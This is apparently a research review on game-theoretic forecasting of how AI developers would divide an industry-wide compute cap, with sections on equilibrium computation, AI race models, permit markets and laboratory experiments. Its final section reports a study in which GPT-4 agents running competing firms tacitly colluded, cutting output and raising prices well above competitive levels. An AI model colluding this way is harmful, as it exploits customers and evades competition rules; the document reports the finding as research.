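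It is easier to guarantee that the optimistic problem has a solution. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* gives one main condition, that E has a closed graph. If a sequence of caps and equilibria approaches some cap and division, that division must be an equilibrium under that cap. Aussel, Lasluisa and Salas (2024), in *Cardinality Constraints in Single-Leader-Multi-Follower games*, prove that E has a closed graph when the followers' payoffs are continuous and their options are bounded and vary continuously. The leader then has an optimal choice unless its target is impossible. They also give an example in which the target is impossible even though the followers' equilibrium is unique and varies smoothly with the leader's decision. A regulator that wanted a total of at least 100 units with no more than 40 for A would also have an impossible target, because B never takes more than 50.

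*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) proves existence results for both forecasts when each follower pursues several goals at once. This setup may describe AI developers better than a single payoff does, if they want both profit and capability and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

### Multipliers that mislead

Calculating the best cap usually requires turning the two-level problem into a single optimisation problem. The standard approach replaces each firm's problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The computer then chooses the cap, the firms' amounts and the shadow prices together, as if the regulator controlled them all. This gives the optimistic version, because the calculation selects whichever equilibrium is best for the regulator.

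Chaipunya and colleagues give examples in which this replacement produces the wrong answer. In one of them, a leader chooses a number u and two followers choose y_1 and y_2. The leader's loss is

(u − 1)² + y_1² + y_2²,

and each follower must satisfy u·y_i² ≤ 0. If the leader chooses u = 1, each follower has to choose zero, and the leader's loss is zero, the best possible. But the constraint leaves the followers no room at all, and no multiplier satisfies their KKT conditions. The computer therefore rejects u = 1 and returns u = 0, with a loss of 1.

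The replacement is safe for global solutions if the followers' problems are convex and Slater's condition holds, meaning that each follower has some option strictly inside its limits whatever the leader does. Chaipunya and colleagues say that their results extend to shared constraints of Rosen's kind. In the example, a simple cap on a total avoids the problem even when it leaves a firm with nothing, because an optimum always has multipliers if the constraints are linear. A curved limit, such as one on the product of the two developers' amounts, needs more care because it lacks this guarantee.

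A search that tries only small changes can also wrongly rule out a higher cap because of how it assigns the multipliers. Suppose the shared cap is 120 and A's private limit is 70, with A holding 70 units and B holding 50. Both limits stop A from expanding, so its shadow price of 60 could belong to either. If the search has assigned all 60 to the shared cap, the KKT conditions require the developers to use that cap in full. Raising it to 121 would leave a unit unused, so the search stops at 120. If it had assigned the 60 to the private limit, it could have raised the shared cap freely.

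The error is harmless here because the extra room has no use. In other problems, it could make the search stop at a poor cap. Chaipunya and colleagues show that, under the same two conditions, a local solution is genuine if it remains a local solution for every possible set of multipliers, but they concede this is hard to verify. Aussel, Lasluisa and Salas find similar false solutions when a leader limits how many of the followers' choices can be above zero.

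A pessimistic regulator faces a harder calculation. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt show that the optimistic problem can be rewritten with a single artificial follower, while the pessimistic one becomes a three-level problem. With linear payoffs and constraints, the optimistic problem is NP-complete, so it can be very hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. The pessimistic problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe to be harder. To confirm that a cap is safe, the regulator has to rule out every bad equilibrium, so finding one good equilibrium isn't enough. These results concern the hardest cases as problems grow, so they may not matter much for one cap and five developers.

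### What a unique VE makes possible

The calculation is much easier if each cap has exactly one VE and the regulator assumes that the developers reach it. Each cap then has one loss, so the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts are the same. The regulator can also work out how the division would respond to a small change in the cap, and use this to improve its choice step by step. For A and B, these methods would all return a cap of 90 without showing that A might take all 90 units.

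Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues (2020), in *Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games*, develop a method for finding a local Stackelberg equilibrium when each follower's costs depend on a combination of everyone's choices. They assume that the followers reach a VE and that the leader is optimistic if there are several. The main obstacle is the KKT condition that the shadow price times the unused part of the cap must be zero. Because either the price is zero or the cap is full, the permitted points lie along two lines that meet at a corner, with no interior for ordinary algorithms to move through.

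Fabiani and colleagues loosen the condition so that the product may be as large as a small number θ, and then solve a series of simpler convex problems. The regulator can exploit the looser condition. With a cap of 100 and θ = 51, it would allow 74.5 units for A and 24.5 for B at a shadow price of 51, although one unit is unused. A regulator that wants A to have fewer units would prefer this to the true VE of 75 and 25. A smaller θ reduces the error. Fabiani and colleagues test the method on charging electric vehicles. It finds a local solution, which is the best among nearby choices but perhaps not the best overall.

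Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2023) object in *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* that the 2020 method relies on an assumption that is hard to verify for the pricing problems they study. Their own model has no shared cap, so it avoids the difficulty that a cap creates. The operators of electric taxi fleets in the model have only private constraints, which gives a unique equilibrium for every set of prices. All the operators pay the same prices, so the leader doesn't have to justify treating competitors differently.

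*Computing Algorithm for an Equilibrium of the Generalized Stackelberg Game* keeps the shared constraints. Under its general definition, a leader's choice is acceptable if the best equilibrium that can follow it is at least as good for the leader as the worst equilibrium that can follow every other choice. This test is very weak when there are many equilibria. If a regulator wants A to be as close as possible to 70 units, for example, every cap from 45 to 145 would pass. But if the followers' marginal costs are strongly monotone, each choice has only one VE, and when the test is applied to VEs alone, only a cap of 90 passes.

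The method then combines all the followers into one artificial follower whose best choice is the VE, and adjusts the leader's decision in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. Suppose the regulator starts from a cap of 100 and minimises (x_A − 70)². At the VE, A has 75 units and gains half a unit for each unit added to the cap, so the slope of the loss is 2 × 5 × ½ = 5. Subtracting the slope from the cap gives 95, and repeating the calculation gives 92.5, then 91.25. Each step halves the distance to 90, the cap at which A has 70 units.

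More recent methods are designed for larger or more complicated problems. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) uses only first derivatives, so each step takes less computation, but it again assumes that the followers' game is strongly monotone. Bemporad gives an example in which eight followers share a cap of 1, and the leader sets prices to bring their total close to 0.9 while also considering revenue. His software finds the prices and an equilibrium in about a second.

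In *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games*, Franci, Fabiani and colleagues (2024) drop the usual assumption of a unique equilibrium, which they call "quite restrictive", especially when the followers share constraints. They study several leaders, such as ride-hailing platforms that each set terms for their own drivers. They still look for VEs, by giving each leader's followers one common multiplier for each shared constraint. A yes-or-no variable records whether each constraint binds, so standard software can search all combinations of binding and non-binding constraints instead of only the nearby ones. If there are several VEs, each leader assumes its followers will choose the one it prefers.

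*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) also allows several VEs. The followers' game need only be monotone, not strongly monotone, so the method covers developers that earn the same profit on every unit of compute. The payoffs of such developers don't determine how they divide the cap, so the regulator's forecast would depend on the small term that the modeller adds in Tikhonov's method.

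## Whether the assumptions hold for AI developers

The forecasts for developers A and B assume that returns diminish, that compute comes in amounts of any size, that the forecaster knows the payoffs, that everyone chooses once, and that a fixed set of firms obeys the cap. Real AI developers fit none of these assumptions exactly. Most of the differences still leave a wide range of possible divisions, and some widen it. The differences cause more problems for the methods that pick one division from that range.

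### Do returns to compute diminish?

Rosen's existence theorem requires concave payoffs, and a common shadow price determines a unique division of the cap only if each developer values each additional unit less than the one before.

By the most basic measure of a model's quality, returns do diminish. That measure is loss, or how badly the model predicts text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the scaling law

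loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP. Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the loss above 1.7. They conclude that even companies that scale up much faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. They are less sure that this holds for models that learn from data they generate themselves.

A small fall in error can still be worth a lot. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers tasks that a model completes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(½)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. (Real models are less tidy, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.)

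Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, find that current spending on training would maximise a monopolist's profit only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality, roughly as quality to the power 0.77. Even then, quality rises so slowly with compute that revenue in their model would grow only as about the 0.23 power of training compute, so sales alone give A and B diminishing returns to compute.

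Rewards for being first are a likelier source of increasing returns. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With two labs, the chance that a lab wins is then

1/(1 + e^(−0.075m)),

where m is its lead in months. The chance is 14% for a lab two years behind, 29% for one a year behind, and 50% for one that has caught up. The second year of catching up adds 21 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first, so the lagging lab has increasing returns to speed. Once it is ahead, its returns diminish.

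Gan chose the 0.075 so that labs in the model put half of their compute into capability research, rather than measuring it. The market for released models looks less like a race with one winner. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that the leading models change often and that no single model dominates across uses. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the sum of squared market shares fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in three years, which is equivalent to going from about two equal firms to nearly five. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) also finds usage spreading across developers. Customers can switch models easily, but a developer that automates AI research before its rivals might gain a lead that switching could not undo. Present market shares are therefore weak evidence of how large that prize would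 be.

### When each unit is worth more than the last

Suppose that the prize dominates and the two developers' payoffs are

u_A = x_A² and u_B = x_B².

Each developer's marginal payoff is now twice the amount it has, so both always want more. Under a cap of 100, every division of the full 100 units is a GNE, so A can end up with anything from 0 to 100 units, instead of 50 to 100.

The variational equilibrium (VE) no longer gives a single forecast. A division of 50 and 50 passes the test because both marginal payoffs are 100. A division of 100 and 0 also passes. A's marginal payoff is then 200 and B's is zero, but A already has everything. A division of 0 and 100 passes for the same reason, with the roles reversed. A division of 60 and 40 fails because the marginal payoffs are 120 and 80.

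The variational inequality also has a fourth solution, in which neither developer has any units and both marginal payoffs are zero. This isn't an equilibrium, because either developer would gain by taking units. The earlier proof that every VE is a GNE assumed concave payoffs, and *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) also makes the result conditional on an assumption.

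Of the three that are equilibria, the 50-50 split is probably the least likely to last if money can change hands, though it looks the most natural. It gives the developers 5,000 points between them, the lowest total for any full division, while giving all 100 units to one developer yields 10,000. A would pay up to 7,500 points for B's 50 units, and B would accept anything above 2,500. A uniform charge can't sustain the even split either. At 100 points a unit, the shadow price there, each developer would pay 5,000 for compute worth 2,500 and would do better to use none. Doubling A's payoff moves this middle solution to 33.3 units for A and 66.7 for B, so the developer that values compute more gets less.

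Tradable permits would therefore tend to give one developer all the compute. Private limits would still prevent this. If each developer had a limit of 70 units alongside the shared cap, A would have between 30 and 70 units.

### Compute that comes in lumps

The theory assumes that a developer can adjust its compute use by any amount, however small. In practice, developers build whole data centres and commit to whole training runs. Once the compute is built, they can move it between uses fairly freely. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit them.

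If compute comes only in data centres of 30 units, three centres fit under a cap of 100, leaving ten units unused. With the original payoffs, in which A wants 100 units and B wants 50, the equilibria become three separate divisions, with 90, 60 or 30 units for A and the rest of the 90 for B. B takes 60 units in the last of these because it would rather have ten too many than 20 too few. Moving the cap anywhere between 90 and 119 would change nothing, so a regulator that made a small cut and saw no response might wrongly conclude that developers don't value compute.

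Lumps can also remove every equilibrium. Let A want to match B's capacity, and let B want the two of them to supply a market of exactly 50 units:

u_A = −(x_A − x_B)² and u_B = −(x_A + x_B − 50)².

If compute were divisible, the only equilibrium under a cap of 100 would be 25 units each. If it comes in centres of 50 units, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each developer makes a definite choice. When neither developer has a centre, B builds one. A then builds one to match, B closes its own because the market is oversupplied, and A closes its centre too, which returns them to the start. Neither developer gains by building two centres.

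The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each developer builds with probability ½. The total is then 0 units with probability ¼, 50 with probability ½ and 100 with probability ¼. A tighter cap of 50 units would make the forecast definite again, with B having the only centre and A having no room to match it.

A limit on the number of active developers, such as "no more than three may train frontier models at once", raises similar difficulties. Aussel and colleagues warn that such a shared limit may break the convexity and continuity that proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on, and they leave it to later work.

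### Hidden plans

An equilibrium can last even if developers know little. At a split of 60 and 40, A needs to know only its own payoff and that no units are left. The regulator needs to know much more, because the range depends on what both developers want.

Some of the relevant facts are public. According to Gan's paper on compute allocation, one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But the regulator needs to know how much another unit of compute would be worth to a company, and accounts show only how the company used the compute it had. Rivals may be better informed than the regulator. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a finding by US Federal Trade Commission staff that partnerships give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about AI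 developers. Some of those providers also develop their own models.

A Bayesian version of the game would represent this uncertainty. It needs a list of each developer's possible payoffs, which theorists call types, and a probability for each type. A developer's strategy then gives an amount for each of its types, and in equilibrium each type's amount maximises its expected payoff. The modeller must also decide whether the cap must hold for every combination of types or only on average.

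Suppose B wants either 50 or 20 units, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If B plans to take what it wants and the cap must always hold, A can use no more than 50. Half the time B takes only 20, so 30 units go unused. If A planned for B's average demand of 35 and took 65, the total would reach 115 whenever B wanted 50. The uncertainty doesn't narrow the forecast, because A could still have anything from 50 to 100 units in equilibrium, and the regulator now has to allow for unused compute as well.

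### More than one round

Each unit of compute can do more as algorithms improve, so a fixed cap becomes looser over time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms double the effective compute from the same hardware about every eight months. At that rate, a cap of 100 units would allow the equivalent of 200 of today's units after eight months. To hold effective compute at today's level for two years, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 12.5 units by the end of that period.

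Technical progress also changes how much compute developers want. In Hao and Merrill's model, cheaper hardware leads a firm to use more training compute if compute limits it, but doesn't change the best model size if the firm has run out of data. A cap could therefore stop binding on one developer while constraining another more.

Firms that expect a cap can also build ahead of it. Suppose firm A has 40 units and adds four a month, firm B has 30 and adds two, and the regulator will let each firm keep what it has when the total reaches 100. They reach the cap after five months, when A has 60 units and B has 40. If only A doubles its pace, it finishes with 64, and if only B does, it finishes with 45. If both do, they finish with 60 and 40 again, but in half the time. Each firm has a reason to build faster whatever the other does, so announcing the cap would speed up the growth the regulator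 wanted to slow.

A dynamic model must specify how compute and capability grow from one period to the next, what each firm observes before it chooses again, and how much it values later periods. It also has more shadow prices. With n firms and a binding cap in each of T periods, the equilibrium conditions leave (n − 1)T unknowns free. For five developers and eight quarters, that is 32, compared with four in a single round.

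Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, note that modellers usually remove this freedom by giving every player the same multipliers. Many numerical solvers tend to produce that solution even when the user has not required equal multipliers. A regulator could therefore commission a dynamic model, receive one path for the industry, and not realise that the solver had in effect determined which path it was. Pustilnik and Borrelli give a method that also finds other equilibria.

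Permits that firms can save, as in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, also link one period to the next. If A and B received 100 permits a year and used 70 in the first, they could use 130 in the second. The cap would then limit the running total but not the speed of development in any one year.

Repeated choices may also let firms restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they study is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader waits for the safe level or its rival to catch up. When the risk is high, this second equilibrium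 remains, but racing is no longer an equilibrium.

This would make even the total under a cap hard to forecast, since firms that restrained themselves might use less than the cap allowed. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. A regulator might therefore slow developers more by making them disclose their internal models than by adjusting the cap.

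### Entry, exit and uncounted compute

The example has only two firms, A and B, but Demirer and colleagues document rapid growth in the number of companies that create models, driven by open-source entrants. Few of these companies are likely to compete for frontier-scale compute, but one new large developer could change the forecast a great deal.

Suppose a third developer also wants 50 units under the cap of 100. It and B could then fill the cap without A, so the lower end of A's range would fall from 50 units to 0, while the upper end would stay at 100. At the VE, A would have 66.7 units and the other two 16.7 each. An incumbent that expected a new entrant would have another reason to claim units early. Firms can also leave the market. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose their capabilities and then their prices, and finds that only one remains if the market's revenue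 potential is too small.

The OECD describes a web of investments and partnerships among firms in AI infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and Amazon provide most of the advanced cloud computing. If one of them supplied both A and B, its contracts might decide how A and B divided the cap, and a model with two independent players would leave out the firm with the most influence over the division.

The theory also assumes that the regulator counts every unit. A developer could move work abroad or, as might happen under California's SB 27, outsource it or choose a favourable measure. Suppose that A can run 30 units outside the cap. It then wants only 70 counted units, so its counted share ranges from 50 to 70. The industry now looks more even and more predictable to the regulator than before, but A actually has between 80 and 100 units, and the industry total is 130.

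### Formal models of AI rivalry

Researchers have begun to model how AI firms respond to regulation and to one another. These models describe the firms' motives in more detail than the two-developer example does, but few include anything like a shared cap.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The general company brings the model to safety level β_0, the specialist raises it to β_1, and they share revenue that grows with β_1. In the simplest version their payoffs are

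U_G = δrβ_1 − c_0β_0² and U_D = (1 − δ)rβ_1 − c_1(β_1 − β_0)²,

where r is revenue per unit of safety, δ is the general company's share of it, and c_0 and c_1 set the costs.

Suppose r = 4, revenue is split equally and costs are 1. With no rule, the general company chooses a safety level of 1, the specialist raises it to 2, and each earns 3. If a rule requires only the specialist to reach 1.6, the general company can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. The general company then earns 3.2, the specialist's payoff falls to 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Minimums of 1.2 for the general company and 2.4 for the specialist would instead raise safety to 2.4 and both payoffs to 3.36, because neither company could leave the work to the other.

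These minimums are private limits. The specialist can't go below the safety level it inherits from the general company, so its options depend on that company's choice, but the two firms don't divide a fixed amount of anything.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which cloud providers choose how much compute a model uses to answer each query. In one example, a provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1, and it charges 25% more than its cost. Customers value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The provider earns more from the 90% answer and keeps its customers, because its rival's offer is even worse for them. But the value of the answer minus its cost falls from $1.15 to $0.80. In the paper's experiments with real models, this kind of market can be up to 19% inefficient.

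The providers choose from a finite list of compute levels, yet a pure equilibrium always exists. Every change that benefits the provider making it also raises a potential function, and because there are finitely many combinations of levels, these improvements must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The game has no shared constraint, and the compute a provider uses on one task doesn't limit what it can use on another. If a regulator capped the providers' total compute on a task, an equilibrium would still exist, because every permitted improvement would still raise the potential.

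Gan's race model comes closer to the proposals for AI developers. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. It gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. When three labs race, they put 50% of their compute into research, the "takeoff" lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that set the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff would lower that share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario from the AI Futures Project and are not estimates.

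Such a rule is a private limit of the same form as SB 27's. Gan states that adding a lab to the model "does not divide a fixed industry stock". The research share rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, partly because each new lab brings its own compute. Under a shared cap, a new lab would have to take compute from the others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed as the number of firms changes. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. The model therefore concerns how firms use their resources, whereas the theory of shared caps concerns how a fixed total is divided among firms.

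| Model | What the firms choose | Policy or comparison | Shared constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Investment in safety and performance | Minimum safety levels | None |
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | Compute per query | An auction for each query | None |
| Gan | Share of own compute for research | One research share for all labs | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development | Disclosure of capabilities | None |
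| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | Fewer firms, resource limits, public entry | Fixed total, but no contest over it |

In other recent models, regulation applies to one firm at a time or works through prices. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies penalties for a developer whose model falls below a threshold of openness, which is a private limit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies minimum safety investments for an AI provider and the competing firms that use its model. It finds that a moderate minimum for the provider always helps if the competing firms also invest in safety. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), compute subsidies benefit consumers only when the costs of compute or data preparation are fairly low. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023),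 an earlier race model in which firms buy compute at a set price, finds that a large enough subsidy to one firm can make the race as safe as the regulator wants.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. When firms are few, however, it also lowers the risk of disaster once that AI arrives, because they spend part of the extra on safety. UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's suggestion that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A tight cap on all compute could instead raise the risk of disaster in an industry of two or three developers, by leading them to cut safety work along with research. A regulator could reduce this danger by capping only capability research, as SB 27 and Larsen and Dean propose, if it could distinguish that research from safety work.

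## Evidence from markets and experiments with shared limits

No AI developer appears to have operated under a binding industry-wide compute cap, so the evidence on how well equilibrium forecasts work is indirect. It comes from studies of electricity producers, polluters with tradable permits, laboratory volunteers and, more recently, language models used to simulate firms.

### Electricity prices

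Electricity is one of the easier industries to forecast, because engineers know roughly what each power plant costs to run and the markets publish their prices. The usual model is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses a quantity and the price depends on the total.

Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, tested this model on three restructured US markets: California, New England and PJM, which then covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and some neighbouring areas. For the summer of 1999, they simulated the price if every producer took the price as given, and the price at the Nash equilibrium of the Cournot game, and compared both with actual prices.

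The Cournot model fitted well only when it included the producers' existing commitments to retail customers. In New England and PJM, many producers had promised to supply households and businesses at prices fixed in advance. Simulations without these commitments produced prices far above the actual ones, and production costs more than 45% higher than in simulations that included them.

The reason is visible in a producer's profit. Suppose that firm i produces q_i units and has already sold r_i of them at a fixed price. If P(Q) is the market price when total output is Q, its profit is

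P(Q)(q_i − r_i) + fixed retail revenue − cost of producing q_i.

The firm gains from a higher market price only on the q_i − r_i units it has not already sold at a fixed price. Suppose two producers each have costs of $10 a unit and the market price is 100 − Q dollars. With no commitments, each produces 30 units and the price is $40. If each has already sold 30 units at a fixed price, each produces 40 and the price is $20. A forecaster who knew every cost but did not know about the retail contracts would predict a price of $40, twice the actual price.

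This is good evidence that firms respond to incentives roughly as equilibrium theory predicts, at least where outsiders can measure costs. It doesn't show how firms choose among many equilibria. The producers in this model affect one another through the price, so each one's options are fixed and Nash's ordinary definition applies.

Contracts could matter just as much for AI developers. Suppose developer B has promised its customers 40 units of compute and must pay them 100 points for each unit it falls short. Under a cap of 100, developer A could still have anything from 50 to 100 units in a generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE). But the variational equilibrium (VE) would move from 75 units for A and 25 for B to 60 for A and 40 for B, because B's fortieth unit is now worth far more to it than its forty-first. A regulator that relied on the VE and didn't know about the contract would be wrong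 about each developer's share by 15 units.

### Permit markets

Permit markets have a shared cap, and trading in them should bring firms' shadow prices together. The best-known test is the US Acid Rain Program, which began to limit sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1995. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) estimated each plant's marginal cost, meaning the cost of cutting its emissions a little further. They found that trading could eventually save $700–800 million a year compared with a rule setting the same emission rate for every plant. But plants missed most of the possible savings in 1995 and 1996, which means that their marginal costs still differed widely.

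The VE would therefore have poorly predicted how much each utility emitted in those first two years. This may be partly because utilities were new to trading and had already signed coal contracts or installed equipment. AI developers might adapt faster, but a cap on compute could be out of date within two years.

Southern California's RECLAIM programme, which limits nitrogen oxide emissions, offers a test of whether the initial grant of permits affects who ends up polluting. The programme randomly assigned plants to two overlapping permit cycles, so some of the variation in grants was unrelated to the plants themselves. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff used this variation in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2013) and could not reject the hypothesis that a plant's emissions were independent of its grant. The theory predicts this independence in a market where nobody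 influences the price, though failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

The same programme also shows how such a market can go wrong. During the California electricity crisis of 2000, permit prices rose roughly tenfold. Charles Kolstad and Frank Wolak (2003) found evidence that some electricity producers willingly paid high prices for permits because this helped them justify charging more for electricity. Their interest in the electricity market distorted the permit market, much as A's interest in B's customers distorted permit trading in the two-developer example. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the permit market and let them pay a fee of about $15,000 a ton instead. Developers that remembered this might reasonably expect a regulator to relax a compute cap too if it became expensive enough.

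### Volunteers who share a resource

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so there is no doubt about what the equilibrium is. The classic experiments on shared resources are those that Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker describe in *Rules, Games, and Common-Pool Resources* (1994). Eight people each received tokens in every round and could put them in a private account or a common pool. A token in the private account earned 5 cents. If the group put X tokens into the pool, the pool paid out

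23X − 0.25X² cents,

and each person received a share in proportion to the tokens they had contributed.

The group earns the most if it puts 36 tokens into the pool. At the Nash equilibrium, each person puts in eight, for a total of 64, and the group gets about 39% of the largest possible gain over the private account. The equilibrium is the same whether each person has 10 tokens or 25, because eight is below both.

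When people had 10 tokens each, groups did about as badly as predicted. When they had 25, groups did considerably worse than predicted, especially in the early rounds. Individuals didn't settle on the predicted eight tokens in either case. Some contributed far more and others far less, so the prediction was less accurate for individuals than the group average suggested. This is discouraging for a regulator that needs to know how a total is divided, because the equilibrium didn't predict individual shares even though it was unique.

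In a related experiment in which each participant had 25 tokens, groups' share of the possible gain rose from about a fifth to roughly three-quarters when they could talk before every round, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. Antitrust law would make such conversations risky for competing developers.

Amnon Rapoport, David Budescu and Ramzi Suleiman came closer to testing a shared cap in a series of experiments in the 1990s. Each member of a group requested an amount from a common pool. Everyone got what they had requested if the total did not exceed the pool, and otherwise nobody got anything. When the size of the pool is known, every division that exactly uses it up is an equilibrium, as in Nash's demand game. In most of the experiments, the group knew only the range of possible sizes.

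When people made their requests in turn, those who went early asked for more than those who went late, though the difference was smaller than the equilibrium predicts. The order still had some effect when people knew their place in the queue but not the earlier requests, even though late movers could in principle have asked for as much as anyone else. People seem to have treated the order partly as a convention about who was entitled to more.

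These results support only a moderate version of the forecast based on who claims first. If A filed its claim before B and the first firm took all it wanted, A would get all 100 units. The experiments suggest that people who go first often leave something for the rest. A company with shareholders might not, especially if it could ruin a competitor by taking everything. The participants were also alike, whereas A wants twice as much as B. A more direct test of GNE selection would give two people the payoffs of A and B, set a cap of 100 and record which divisions they reached under different orders of play.

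Other experimenters have tested proportional rationing, in which firms claim what they like and an administrator scales the claims down. In the two-developer example, this rule led A and B to claim 1,000 units each. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012) reports an experiment in which volunteers acted as two retailers ordering from one supplier with limited capacity. The volunteers inflated their orders much less than the Nash equilibrium predicted. Their orders moved towards the equilibrium with practice, but might never have reached it.

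Chen and colleagues got a better fit from quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(u/β),

where u is the option's expected payoff given how the others behave, and β measures how error-prone people are. As β approaches zero, people choose only the best options, as in a Nash equilibrium. This approach gives a regulator a probability for each possible claim, which the other selection rules mostly do not. But somebody has to estimate β from past behaviour, and developers have no past behaviour under a cap.

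### Language models as firms

Firms may increasingly leave decisions about quantities to AI agents, which might not behave like people or textbook firms. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models run competing firms for up to 300 periods. In each period, a model chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. It received the market's total production, the price and its own results, but not the equations behind them or its competitors' identities. It could also leave notes on plans and insights for the next period.

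The price in their market is inversely proportional to total production. Customers therefore always spend the same total amount, and each firm's share of that spending equals its share of production. The firms are dividing a fixed sum of money, although they face no limit on how much they can produce.

In the version with two identical firms, customers spend 300 in total. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units at a cost of 0.5 per unit, the price is 1, and each firm earns 60 after investing 15. If both cut production to 75, the price doubles and each earns 97.5. But either firm alone could then increase its profit to about 110 by raising production to 137 units. Without an agreement, the firms would probably not keep to the cuts.

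Against an opponent that always played the Nash quantity, GPT-4 reached that quantity in all three runs, after an average of 30 periods. Against an opponent that always chose its best response to the previous period, the market again reached the Nash price. When two copies of GPT-4 faced each other, both restricted output, and average prices in nine runs were between 10% and more than 80% above the Nash level.

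In the markets with more firms, the firms differed in size. In the six-firm market, the largest firm had 31.4% of production at the Nash equilibrium and the smallest had 4.6%.

| Market | Firms required to play best responses | Runs | Price compared with the Nash level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | None | 9 | 10% to over 80% higher |
| Five firms | None | 3 | 12% to 32% higher |
| Five firms | Two largest | 3 | Almost the same |
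| Six firms | None | 3 | About 8% to 20% higher |
| Six firms | Largest | 2 | Within 5% |
| Six firms | Two largest | 2 | The same |

Prices 8% to 20% above the Nash level correspond to total output 7% to 17% below its own Nash level. The larger firms accounted for most of this reduction. In the five-firm market, the smallest firm produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit.

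Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion and argue that it was deliberate. The models almost always chose the most profitable investment, so they could evidently optimise. And if all the firms had switched to best responses at any point, they would have reached the Nash equilibrium within a few periods. The second argument is weakened by the fact that the models never saw the equations used to calculate the best responses. GPT-4's success against predictable opponents is better evidence, although it is harder to learn from two firms that are both experimenting than from one whose behaviour doesn't change. Whether or not the collusion was deliberate, the equilibrium forecast erred consistently in one direction.

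This could mislead a regulator about whether a cap would bind. In the two-firm market, the two copies of GPT-4 produced a total of roughly 165 to 275 units, so a cap of 280 would hardly have affected them. A regulator relying on the Nash total of 300 units would expect the same cap to force a cut.

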